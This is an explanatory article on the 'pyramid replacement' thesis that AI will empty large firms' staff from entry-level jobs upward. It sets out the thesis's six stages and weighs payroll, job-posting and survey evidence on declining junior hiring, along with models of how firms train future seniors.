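# Pyramid replacement: the thesis that AI empties organizations from entry-level jobs upward

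## The thesis, its six stages and the incentives behind them

Pyramid replacement is a predicted process in which artificial intelligence replaces the office staff of large companies layer by layer, from the most junior upward. The writer Luke Drago coined the name in early 2025 and developed the idea with his co-author Rudolf Laine. The pyramid is a company's staff drawn by rank, with many juniors at the bottom and few executives at the top. Drago and Laine predict that companies will first cut back hiring for the bottom layer, then dismiss what is left of it, and later do the same to managers and, in some cases, executives.

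The thesis makes two claims, and the first could be true without the second. The first is that AI hits entry-level jobs, meaning first professional jobs that need little or no experience, before it hits others. The second is that it then moves up to more senior jobs. A company could stop recruiting graduates and keep its managers for decades, so even a well-documented fall in graduate hiring would not show that managers are next.

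### Two versions of the essay

The idea first appeared in *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*, a post on Drago's blog. He published the post between January 2025, when his essay on what he calls the intelligence curse came out, and April 2025. At the end he promises a piece on solutions within weeks, which seems to be Drago and Laine's *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, published on 9 April 2025.

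Later that month, Drago and Laine turned the post into the second chapter of their series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The chapter is the first step in a longer argument that governments and companies that earn their income from AI lose the incentive to invest in people. In his 2025 announcement of the series, Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, summarized the chapter as describing a hollowing out of companies that "starts with entry-level hiring freezes and moves upward through waves of layoffs".

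Drago also co-founded Workshop Labs, a start-up whose plan follows from the thesis. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Confronting the Intelligence Curse, w/ Luke Drago of Workshop Labs*, he described the plan as tuning AI models to one person's work and securing the data so that neither Workshop Labs nor an employer can use it to automate that work. He therefore has a commercial stake in people taking the prediction seriously, though the business makes sense only if they can still avoid the outcome.

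### How a large firm refills its bottom layer

Every year a large office-based firm recruits a new class of analysts or trainees through career fairs, internships and the best universities it can attract. It then spends a good deal of time training them, because they know little about the business. They get the simplest tasks, which are dull but teach them how the company runs, and some of them go on to manage later intakes. As people higher up retire or move to other firms, others are promoted to fill the gaps, so a firm that wants to keep its shape has to hire again at the bottom.

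It can also shrink just by not hiring, and most of what Drago and Laine expect in the early stages follows from that.

They restrict the model to firms built this way. Drago set the line at more than 500 employees, a number he called somewhat arbitrary. The model excludes small businesses, which have looser structures and less clearly defined jobs, and governments, which find it hard to dismiss people. It also excludes companies that do physical work, because they hire and fire differently and would need robots, which he thought were further off than artificial general intelligence (AGI). He used OpenAI's definition of AGI as an AI system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

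### A cheaper junior, and three ways to respond

Drago and Laine ask the reader to imagine running a large company. In the 2000s it bought everyone laptops. Its analysts got more done, but the company still needed them because a laptop couldn't complete an assignment given in plain English. In 2030 an AI company releases a system that completes any task 20% faster and 10% better than a junior employee. Using it to do one employee's work costs $10,000 a year. Drago and Laine call this a saving of at least 80%, which implies that a junior employee costs the company at least $50,000 a year.

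The figures are made up, and little depends on them. In the earlier post, Drago set a lower threshold, with the process beginning once AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) can produce entry-level work with moderate steering at half an employee's cost or less.

One step in the example covers two different outcomes. The system might let the best analyst do the work of ten, or it might automate the analysts altogether. An analyst who does the work of ten is still an employee, and how many such analysts a firm wants depends on how much analysis it can sell. The six stages leave out the possibility that much cheaper analysis would bring in ten times the orders, in which case the team would stay the same size.

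A firm faced with such a system can do nothing, dismiss the whole layer, or keep its current staff and hire fewer new people. Drago and Laine expect firms that do nothing to regret it quickly, because a competitor will adopt the system and pull ahead. Dismissing everyone at once also goes wrong, because the first agents still have glitches and, in the earlier version, need a person to steer and occasionally correct them.

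The authors expect most firms to roll the tool out slowly, see their best juniors getting more done, and begin to wonder why they recruit so many. Hiring fewer juniors saves money without having to announce layoffs. A firm can also reverse the decision the following year if the agents disappoint, which makes it the natural choice for a manager who is unsure about the technology. The authors don't make this point about reversibility, but it helps their case for the early stages. It doesn't help their case for the later ones, where the cuts are much harder to undo.

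A hypothetical example, which comes from neither version of the essay, shows how quickly a firm can shrink its entry layer without dismissing anyone. Suppose the layer has 100 people and loses 30% of its members a year, half to promotion and half to departure, and the firm normally hires 30 people a year to replace them. If the firm stops hiring, the layer falls to 70 people after one year and 49 after two. Yearly promotions also fall, from 15 to 10.5 to 7.35. If the firm instead hires 15 people a year, the layer falls to 85 after one year and 74.5 after two, and gradually approaches 50.

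The drop in promotions makes the thesis harder to test. If fewer people are promoted into the layer above while people keep leaving it at the usual rate, that layer shrinks even if AI has taken over none of its work. A shrinking middle layer is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that AI has begun taking over mid-level work.

How quickly a layer shrinks depends on turnover. At 10% a year, the same layer would take between six and seven years to halve. Turnover may fall if many firms freeze hiring together, since juniors who want to leave would have fewer places to go.

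### The six stages

The post described the whole sequence, and Drago and Laine divided it into numbered stages for the series. Each stage begins with a new generation of AI systems.

In stage 1, agents can do entry-level work much more cheaply than people can, so firms hire fewer entry-level employees. The thesis predicts that these early agents will be a mix of agents that the large AI laboratories train directly and specialised products that start-ups build around existing language models.

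By stage 2, the systems are easier to direct and work for longer without anyone stepping in. A firm needs very few people for basic tasks, so entry-level hiring ends. Existing juniors keep earning promotions, and the firm also starts to cut recruitment at the next level up.

Firms begin large-scale dismissals in stage 3. The agents now do better work without interruptions from entry-level employees, and most managers oversee more AI systems than people. Firms hesitate to dismiss staff they do not need, partly from inertia and partly because mass layoffs look bad. Some wait for a recession or a poor quarterly report, which lets managers present the layoffs as cost-cutting. Firms in the most competitive industries may not wait. The most junior layers disappear, and the effects begin to reach management.

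A bad quarter only prompts companies to make cuts that AI had already made profitable. If that is right, hiring should decline gradually and layoffs should cluster around downturns. Those layoffs would be hard to attribute to AI, though, because companies also lay people off in downturns for unrelated reasons.

In stage 4, AI can handle all of a company's medium-horizon tasks, which require a moderate amount of planning and execution, and it performs almost every role in the firm. Investors now expect the next round of layoffs, shareholders press for higher earnings, and public resentment grows.

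In stage 5, AI can do all the intellectual work, and does it better without senior managers involved. Many firms decide they need only the C-suite (the chief executive and other top officers) to direct a very large number of agents. Drago and Laine remark in a footnote that this decision is a natural one when the C-suite is making it.

The incentive behind the earlier stages does not explain stage 6. Until then, executives have been removing the people below them, which they have every reason to do, but now someone has to remove the executives. In the thesis, the board does this after noticing that AI systems can follow all the company's internal and external interactions and make strategic decisions faster than a chief executive, whose memory is limited. The firm then runs with no human employees. It is unclear how common this would be, because the main text refers to "a small number of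 firms", while the caption to the accompanying diagram refers to "many companies" managing day to day without people.

Competition is a recurring pressure across the stages. A chief executive may like the junior staff and doubt the technology, but rivals who automate will have lower costs, and eventually the firm must follow them or lose the business. The argument is weaker in markets with less competition. A firm with loyal customers or few competitors can keep its people for much longer, and Drago and Laine list a lack of competitive pressure among the things that could slow the process.

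### Why the bottom goes first

The thesis predicts that AI will replace juniors before managers, even though managers cost more. It assumes that juniors mostly get short, well-defined assignments, while senior people carry out plans that unfold over months or years. Drago and Laine cite a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every seven months. If more senior jobs consist of longer tasks, AI would become able to do junior jobs first and senior ones later.

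Another reason they give is that developers find it harder to train a model on work whose quality nobody can judge objectively. Drago's *The Future of Taste*, an essay from the same period, examines this more closely. Code either works or it doesn't, and a developer can feed that result back to the model at once. But to train a model to decide which company to found, Drago suggests, a developer might have to let it pitch an idea, start the firm and run it to success or failure before scoring the decision. He expects people to keep an advantage for some time in what he calls taste, a strong view of what something should be and the conviction to pursue it before there is evidence that it will work. He isn't sure, and ends by allowing that the next model may have better taste than anyone.

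Senior employees do not always do longer tasks than junior ones. Some junior work is long and messy, and a fair amount of middle management consists of short, routine tasks such as approving expenses and arranging schedules. In those cases, the prediction that AI will replace workers from the bottom up loses its basis.

### Assumptions and caveats

The first version gives its assumptions in more detail than the second. Drago assumed that AI would progress at a slow to medium pace. In his scenario, the first AGI does one employee's work at about an employee's speed, has an advantage mainly because it never takes breaks, and cannot manage itself. Later systems improve on it, but none becomes vastly more intelligent than people overnight. He also assumed that progress continues, that AGI is possible and near, and that software can do the great majority of office tasks. He gave no timetable for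 AI's move up the organization. AI replaces a layer when it can reliably do most of that layer's work and firms have overcome whatever was keeping them from adopting it. He noted that replacement could happen much faster if the first AGI could do everybody's job on the day of its release.

Several of those obstacles could last for years. Both versions list regulation, sceptical investors or executives, unions, and systems that prove expensive or limited in use. A long period without a recession would also slow the replacement, because firms would lack an occasion for layoffs.

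Some parts of a company would empty faster than others. Software engineers are easier to automate than other staff of the same seniority, so the authors suggest picturing a separate pyramid for each function. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Drago gave law as an example. He expects partners to be hard to replace, but a firm could still halve its intake of first-year lawyers, whose work is mostly drudgery. Industries differ too. Technology companies might be largely automatable after one or two more advances, whereas businesses that depend on prestige or personal relationships would take longer to automate, at least in their senior ranks.

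Outside office work, the order might reverse. Drago's interviewer, Gus Docker, suggested that AI could take over invoicing and scheduling, and so replace the managers of manual workers, before robots could do the manual work. Drago thought such companies are flatter anyway, and their jobs might disappear all at once when capable robots arrive.

The earlier post also discusses the objection that a firm without juniors will have no one to promote, but the series leaves that passage out.

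Drago and Laine call the last stage their most speculative. In the post, Drago expected legal barriers to companies owned by AI agents to prevent the empty firm for a very long time, perhaps forever. When he and Laine discuss this stage in the series, they no longer mention the law. They hope instead that long-range planning, taste and local knowledge might keep people better chief executives than AI for years, though only while AI remains worse at those things.

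## What has happened to entry-level hiring

According to the thesis, firms in the first two stages of pyramid replacement will hire fewer juniors, lay off hardly anyone, and leave the ranks above mostly unchanged. US data since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 show something close to this in the occupations where AI can do the most work. Economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. Some also doubt that juniors have fared worse than their seniors, because job postings show a different pattern from payroll records.

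### How economists measure AI exposure

Most employment records do not show whether a worker uses AI. Economists therefore rely on AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI can do or speed up. They usually start from O*NET, an American database that breaks each occupation into tasks. People or language models then rate each task, for instance on whether a language model could greatly reduce the time it takes. An occupation's exposure score is the average of its task ratings, and researchers often sort occupations by score into five groups, from least to most exposed. Software developers and customer service representatives fall in the top group, and home health aides near the bottom.

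Another approach is to look at what people use AI for. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes an index that matches users' requests to O*NET tasks. It separates automating uses, in which the user hands over the task, from complementing uses, in which the user and the model work on it together.

A high exposure score means only that AI could do much of the work, and firms may not be using it. Still, exposure and actual use tend to go together. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) built a score that rises with each generation of AI, from chatbots to agents, and the rise explained about half of the variation in reported AI use across 141 occupations. The bigger difficulty is that exposed occupations have other traits in common. They are mostly desk jobs, employ many graduates and can often be done from home, so anything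 else that hurt educated office work after 2022 can look like an effect of AI.

### The gap in payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The sample leans towards larger firms, which suits the thesis because it is about large firms.

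Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, they would have employed 110 young people for every 100 in 2022. They employed 89, or 19% fewer.

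The same calculation gave 15% with data to July 2025, so the gap has widened. Earlier editions of the study reported declines of 13% and 16%, but those figures aren't comparable because they came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm.

When a young person takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the less exposed group, and both changes widen the gap. A 19% gap therefore does not mean that a fifth of these young people are out of work. Across all occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, though it grew in every older age group.

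Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations mostly kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026, at firms with ADP records going back to 2018. The right-hand column adjusts for the share of graduates in each occupation.

| Age | Gap in growth (percentage points) | Gap after adjusting for education |
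|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the two figures for the youngest group are statistically different from zero, and the adjusted one only at the looser 10% level. There are weaker signs of a decline among slightly older workers. At firms with records since 2021, workers aged 26 to 30 lagged by about 7 points, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures monthly, noted muted evidence of a similar pattern up to age 34. Part of this may reflect people who weren't hired when they were younger, since someone whom no firm hired at 25 in 2023 was 28 in 2026.

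The gap comes from hiring, which fell further for young workers in the exposed occupations. After 2022, workers of all ages became less likely to leave their jobs. Among the young, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised them. This matches stage 1 of the thesis, and there is no sign yet of the layoffs of stage 3. Base pay changed little with exposure, although the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares.

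The losses also vary with how people use AI. In occupations where the use of AI to automate work was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower, and this difference shrank steadily with age. Greater use of AI to complement work was associated with no such loss among young workers and with slightly faster employment growth among those over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this age pattern their most direct evidence of how AI might be affecting employment.

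They suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures contain, and complements tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and mentoring. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. To test the idea, they scored occupations on codified knowledge mainly by the schooling required, and on tacit knowledge mainly by the experience and on-the-job training required. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that scored higher on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that scored higher on tacit knowledge. After they adjusted for the share of graduates, only the result for experienced workers remained. Drago and Laine instead attribute juniors' vulnerability to the shortness of their tasks, and these data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

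### Four weaknesses of the payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Adjusting for education halves the gap, as the table shows. The smaller figure is the better estimate if an occupation's share of graduates stands in for something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, but if it stands in for the codified knowledge that AI handles well, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. It is hard to tell from the data which is right, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

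The timing of the decline also complicates the thesis. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the pandemic boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped once the boom was reversed, which happened by late 2022, but the decline went on for more than three years.

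That argument is strong against the pandemic explanation but weaker against others. A single lasting cut in recruitment keeps shrinking a group for years as smaller intakes replace larger ones, so the employment gap can widen even if the effect on hiring isn't growing. But by the end of 2026, everyone who was between 22 and 25 when ChatGPT came out will have left the age group, and a single cut will not explain any widening after that.

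The ADP firms may also be unrepresentative. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the disagreement. For the office-based companies in Drago and Laine's model, the payroll figures look more reliable than the overall comparison suggests.

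The result is less stable after controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole. The estimates still point to declines for young workers, but their precision varies from sample to sample, and they shifted after improvements to the data processing. In a February 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab said that the declines became statistically significant under the broadest controls only in 2024, and that other factors probably drove the earlier declines.

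### Other American evidence

Studying firms that have adopted AI tests the thesis more directly than studying occupations that could use it. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) combines LinkedIn résumés with job advertisements, and its May 2026 version covers 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up less than 4% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

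Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was down about 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. Slower hiring accounts for most of the drop. Departures also fell, and promotions rose very slightly. Tasks that AI can do became less common in the adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, with no similar change for senior ones.

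The fall began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger think firms may have stopped recruiting for work they expected AI to take over soon, though they can't test this directly. If they are right, hiring could have fallen even without agents that already do junior work cheaply, which Stage 1 of the thesis assumes. Firms that expected too much of AI could also start hiring again.

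*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026) finds a similar break in Census Bureau data that link employers to their workers. The data do not identify occupations, so the paper compares industries within states. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, and stayed stable in less exposed industries. The number of young people hired dropped at once and remained low. The hiring rate, which is hires as a share of young employees, had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because firms had fewer young employees.

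Dominski and colleagues used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. They found that between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure to AI. The same comparison for years before ChatGPT showed almost no relationship. For three-year periods ending in 2025, the decline was only 3 to 5%, so the larger figure depends on data from the first two quarters of 2026. The larger decline may reflect the spread of AI agents, or it may be noise.

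Their breakdown by occupation fits the thesis less well. Office and administrative support accounted for 42% of the decline, and customer service representatives alone for about a quarter. Computer occupations, where exposure rose most, contributed 2%. The loss was clearest among young people without a degree, while the estimate for young graduates was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Drago and Laine's pyramid begins with graduate analysts whom the firm trains and promotes, so a call centre that hires fewer school leavers has lost entry-level jobs but not necessarily the bottom layer of that pyramid.

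Unemployment among young workers in these occupations did not rise, which again suggests that employers slowed hiring. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) also found that the main change was that fewer people moved straight into work from outside the workforce, not that layoffs rose.

### Whether AI is the cause

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage hiring, but they strongly affect construction, which has little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap for the youngest workers fell only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly captures industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs. Tucker estimates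 that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment.

A general hiring slump is harder to rule out. *Looking for the Ladder*, by Iscenko and Curto Millet, argues that wider economic forces rather than AI may explain the decline. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and so has an interest in the answer. When companies keep their staff but stop recruiting, people who do not yet have a job suffer most. This may affect exposed occupations more than others because many require a degree, so their recruits arrive at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same gap appears in jobs that need no degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds. During a slump, AI may also make a first job harder to get by raising the skills required. Rodgers and Kassens, in a study reported by CIO Dive, attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment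 at ages 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills.

Remote work is the most serious rival explanation to AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work makes juniors less attractive to employers because they are harder to supervise from a distance and learn more slowly. Jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones AI can do, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two measures. The paper uses data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, a large difference (two standard deviations) in either AI exposure or suitability for remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. In a regression that included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable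 from zero.

AI exposure and remote work overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate, and the less accurately measured one tends to look weaker than it is. Lambert and Schindler ran simulations and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly poor for this to explain their result. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share. Dominski and colleagues found that allowing for remote work removed up to half of the decline in their data. The studies use different data and define juniors differently, and nobody has yet shown which difference explains the conflicting results. Lambert and Schindler accept that juniors have lost ground but dispute the cause. If they are right, the drop in junior hiring is not evidence of what AI will do to managers.

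Evidence that AI has hurt young workers is mostly weaker in Europe. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) summarizes a German study by Arntz and colleagues that found no statistically significant link between AI exposure and employment at ages 20 to 29 after allowing for remote work and the recession. Arntz and colleagues think the recession is the main cause of young Germans' difficulties. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of actual AI use to official records and found little effect on earnings or hours by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release but before much of the widening in the American data. Studies of other Nordic records have also found little effect on young workers, though Lodefalk and colleagues found a decline in Sweden.

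Fairlie and Wu found no distinct rise in unemployment among recent American graduates through the summer of 2026. This counts against the popular claim that AI has shut graduates out of work, but it is compatible with a fall in entry-level hiring, because graduates can take other jobs and the losses in the Current Population Survey were mainly among people without degrees.

Some firms surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York said they had cut back hiring because of AI, while others said they had added workers to help them use it (Liberty Street Economics, the bank's blog, 2026). The most common response to AI was retraining.

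### Whether juniors were hit harder than seniors

Job advertisements cast doubt on the claim, which Lambert and Schindler accept, that juniors have done worse than seniors. Another study that Rost and Stephany summarize, by Ando and colleagues, examined advertisements in 110 economies. Postings for exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones.

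In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), three New York Fed economists show that US junior and senior postings within occupations highly exposed to AI moved broadly in parallel. They also question AI's role, because postings for exposed occupations began to fall behind before ChatGPT came out and the gap stopped growing after 2023.

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to read the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025. They found that from late 2023, employers moved away from work that AI can do, partly by advertising different jobs and partly by rewriting the tasks within jobs. The shift came earlier in senior postings, mostly through a change in which jobs employers advertised. Rewriting played a larger part in junior postings. The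 six stages leave out this response, in which a company changes its junior jobs but still recruits juniors.

Other data on job advertisements do show a shift away from beginners. Lambert and Schindler found that the share of postings asking for three years' experience or less fell by about 3 percentage points more in occupations exposed to AI, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted AI advertised fewer junior jobs. Results seem to depend on whether researchers identify junior jobs by a data company's label, the experience required or the worker's age.

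The payroll records and the parallel fall in postings could also both be right. Suppose a firm halves its hiring at every level. An entry layer that normally loses 30% of its people a year shrinks by 15% in the first year, while a senior layer that normally loses 10% shrinks by 5%. Postings fall equally at both levels, but the entry layer shrinks three times as fast because juniors leave sooner. This would happen even if AI were no better at their work than at their managers'.

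## Whether replacement climbs from juniors to managers and executives

Stages 3 to 6 of pyramid replacement require firms to hire fewer graduates and also to stop needing the people those graduates would later become. Some executives doubt that this will happen, because juniors are the only source of future senior staff. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business, called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", and asked how a company would manage ten years later when nobody had learned anything.

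Drago anticipated this objection in his original post. He agreed that firms hire beginners partly to find and train future managers. But he argued that an observant firm has little reason to train a new generation, because it will see that AI is still improving and that the firm will soon need few people at any level.

Whether he is right depends on timing. A senior layer with low turnover shrinks slowly, so a firm that stops training juniors has years before the shortage causes problems. If AI can do senior work by then, the firm has saved the cost of training. Otherwise, it must recruit experienced people from competitors, many of which will also have stopped training juniors. The reply explains why a firm that expects AI to take over senior work would stop training juniors, but it gives no independent reason to think that AI will take over that work.

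### A model of the training pipeline

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, modelled firms that still need seniors. Each firm has a fixed amount of work to assign. A senior completes more of it than a junior, and juniors learn by working, so some of them qualify as seniors each year. Some people at both levels leave.

The senior layer keeps its size only if as many people enter it as leave. Let d_h and d_l be the yearly exit rates of seniors and juniors, and q the chance that a junior qualifies in a given year. The number of seniors who leave is d_h times the number of seniors. A junior moves up by staying and qualifying, which has a probability of (1 − d_l) q. Setting the two flows equal gives the long-run junior-to-senior ratio:

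juniors / seniors = d_h / ((1 − d_l) q)

Suppose 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave each year, and a junior has a 10% chance of qualifying. A firm with 100 seniors then loses 10 of them a year. Each junior has an 8% chance of filling one of those places, so the firm needs 125 juniors, or 1.25 per senior. If AI helps juniors learn twice as fast, their chance of qualifying doubles and the ratio halves to 0.625. Friebel and colleagues call a firm with more juniors than seniors a pyramid and one with fewer a diamond, so faster learning would permanently turn this pyramid into a diamond.

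The formula does not include productivity. If AI lets everyone do more, the firm needs fewer people, but the shares of seniors who leave and juniors who qualify stay the same. Both layers therefore shrink by the same proportion in the long run.

Juniors bear nearly all the adjustment at first. The table continues the example, with the added assumptions that a senior does twice as much work as a junior and that AI makes both 10% more productive at the start of year 1. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

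| Year | Seniors | Juniors | Juniors hired that year | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 125 | 35 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 31 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 96 | 104 | 32 | 1.08 |
| Long run | 91 | 114 | 32 | 1.25 |

A 10% gain in productivity cuts a firm's junior hiring from 35 to 5 in the first year. The firm still has all its seniors, and they now do more of the work, which leaves almost none for new recruits. A year later, some seniors have left and few juniors have qualified to replace them, so hiring mostly recovers. Friebel and colleagues call the people who look for a first job during the freeze a "lost cohort". This group misses both the job and the training, while later applicants benefit from the shortage of seniors.

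Hiring can also overshoot. If seniors are far more productive than juniors, the firm first cuts junior hiring so deeply that it later runs short of seniors, then recruits a very large class and ends up with too many seniors again. At the yearly rates in the example, this would happen only if a senior did more than 11 times a junior's work. The paper's simulation of these swings has 41% of seniors leaving and 79% of juniors qualifying in each period, rates that fit periods of several years better than single years.

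The return to 1.25 depends on the productivity gain happening once. If the same firm became 10% more productive every year and its workload never grew, it would need about 9% fewer people each year. Since 10% of its seniors leave each year, it would have to replace very few of them. By the formula's logic, it would then have about one junior for every nine seniors for as long as the gains continued. Repeated gains could therefore keep the junior layer very thin even if AI never did a job alone.

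Firms' foresight does not protect junior jobs in the model. In one version, seniors whom the firm trained itself are more productive than those hired from outside, so the firm has a reason to invest in training. Even then, it does not hire extra juniors to become its future seniors, because a junior who isn't needed for current work costs more in wages than the firm can expect to gain later. Garman's argument therefore better supports the prediction that firms will have to resume hiring juniors than the prediction that they won't stop.

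Growing demand could protect junior jobs. In Friebel and colleagues' model, when new firms can enter the market, cheaper work attracts more orders and more firms. If customers respond strongly enough to lower prices, total junior employment rises.

Friebel and colleagues also examined American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025, classifying jobs requiring two years' experience or less as junior and those requiring six or more as senior. The ratio of junior to senior jobs advertised fell in technology and finance after 2022, and more firms advertised no junior jobs. Friebel and colleagues interpret the falling ratio as a sign of faster learning more than of higher productivity, but they present it only as descriptive evidence. A series of productivity gains would also lower the ratio, so the advertisements cannot show which caused the fall.

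The model and the thesis differ most over what AI does. In the model, AI makes workers more productive or quicker to learn, but a person still does every task. The firm can shrink, but it always needs seniors and therefore juniors. Drago and Laine assume that AI eventually does the work alone. Once it can do a senior's work, the firm no longer has to replace the seniors who leave, and the condition behind the formula no longer holds. The model therefore can't rule out the later stages, but it does show that even a severe hiring freeze is to be expected from AI that never becomes able to do a senior's work alone.

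### What juniors would have learned

Ide (2026) argues in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that automating junior work may do harm even if firms keep hiring as many beginners as before. In Ide's model, each beginner picks up tacit knowledge by working for one expert and reaches that expert's level of skill. Each expert takes on several beginners, so the methods of the best experts spread from one generation to the next.

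When machines take over some of the routine work, the best experts need fewer beginners. The beginners they no longer need find jobs with less skilled experts and learn less. Output rises at once, but it may grow more slowly afterwards because the next generation of experts and mentors is less skilled than it would have been.

Beginners would pay for a place with a better mentor because it would raise their later earnings. But they have no savings, and they cannot borrow against their expertise because lenders could not seize it. Instead, they work for low wages in exchange for training, and automation reduces the value of that work. The best experts therefore offer fewer training places than would benefit society.

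If automation instead cuts the time it takes to supervise a project, a leading expert can run more projects and train more beginners in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI better fits the case where automation reduces training. But the employment studies do not follow juniors who miss out on one job to see who trains them in the next.

Yu and Moon (2026) describe a more direct loss of training in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, which draws on interviews with eight students or recent graduates and six experienced software engineers in South Korea. They concluded that seniors working with AI now do the minor bug fixes and routine coding that juniors used to learn from. None of the eight younger participants had started work, so the study's evidence about workplaces comes from the six engineers, whom Yu and Moon found through their own networks.

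A loss of expertise could slow pyramid replacement by making the remaining seniors scarcer and more valuable, and by giving firms a reason to start training again. It could also speed replacement up if the next generation of managers is less skilled, because AI would then have a lower standard to meet to replace them.

### What managers say they would do

In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy to test directly whether managers prefer AI to a new recruit. Most respondents were chief executives or other senior managers. Each respondent imagined that their firm had a lasting need for more capacity in entry-level work. The survey randomly described this work as either standardised tasks, such as data maintenance and simple research, or tasks that required judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving.

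Managers rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.2 for standardised tasks and 0.54 points lower for complex ones. Managers also thought it more important to have a person check the AI's output on complex tasks, but only by 0.15 points, because they already rated checking at 4.3 out of 5 for simple work.

Both versions described entry-level work, so the difference came from the tasks and not from the rank of the person doing them. This supports the thesis where senior work is more complex. It also implies that a firm could protect its entry-level jobs by giving beginners harder assignments. However, managers were only moderately less willing to use AI for complex work, and were still far from unwilling.

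Before the experiment, the same managers had said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years:

| Expected effect of AI | Entry-level hiring | Hiring of experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want additional experienced staff to work alongside AI. Instead, managers expected, on balance, to hire fewer experienced staff and fewer juniors, with the larger reduction among juniors. This is some of the clearest support for the idea that AI will reduce hiring above the entry level, but most firms expected no change. Managers also gave only the direction of the change, not the number of jobs involved.

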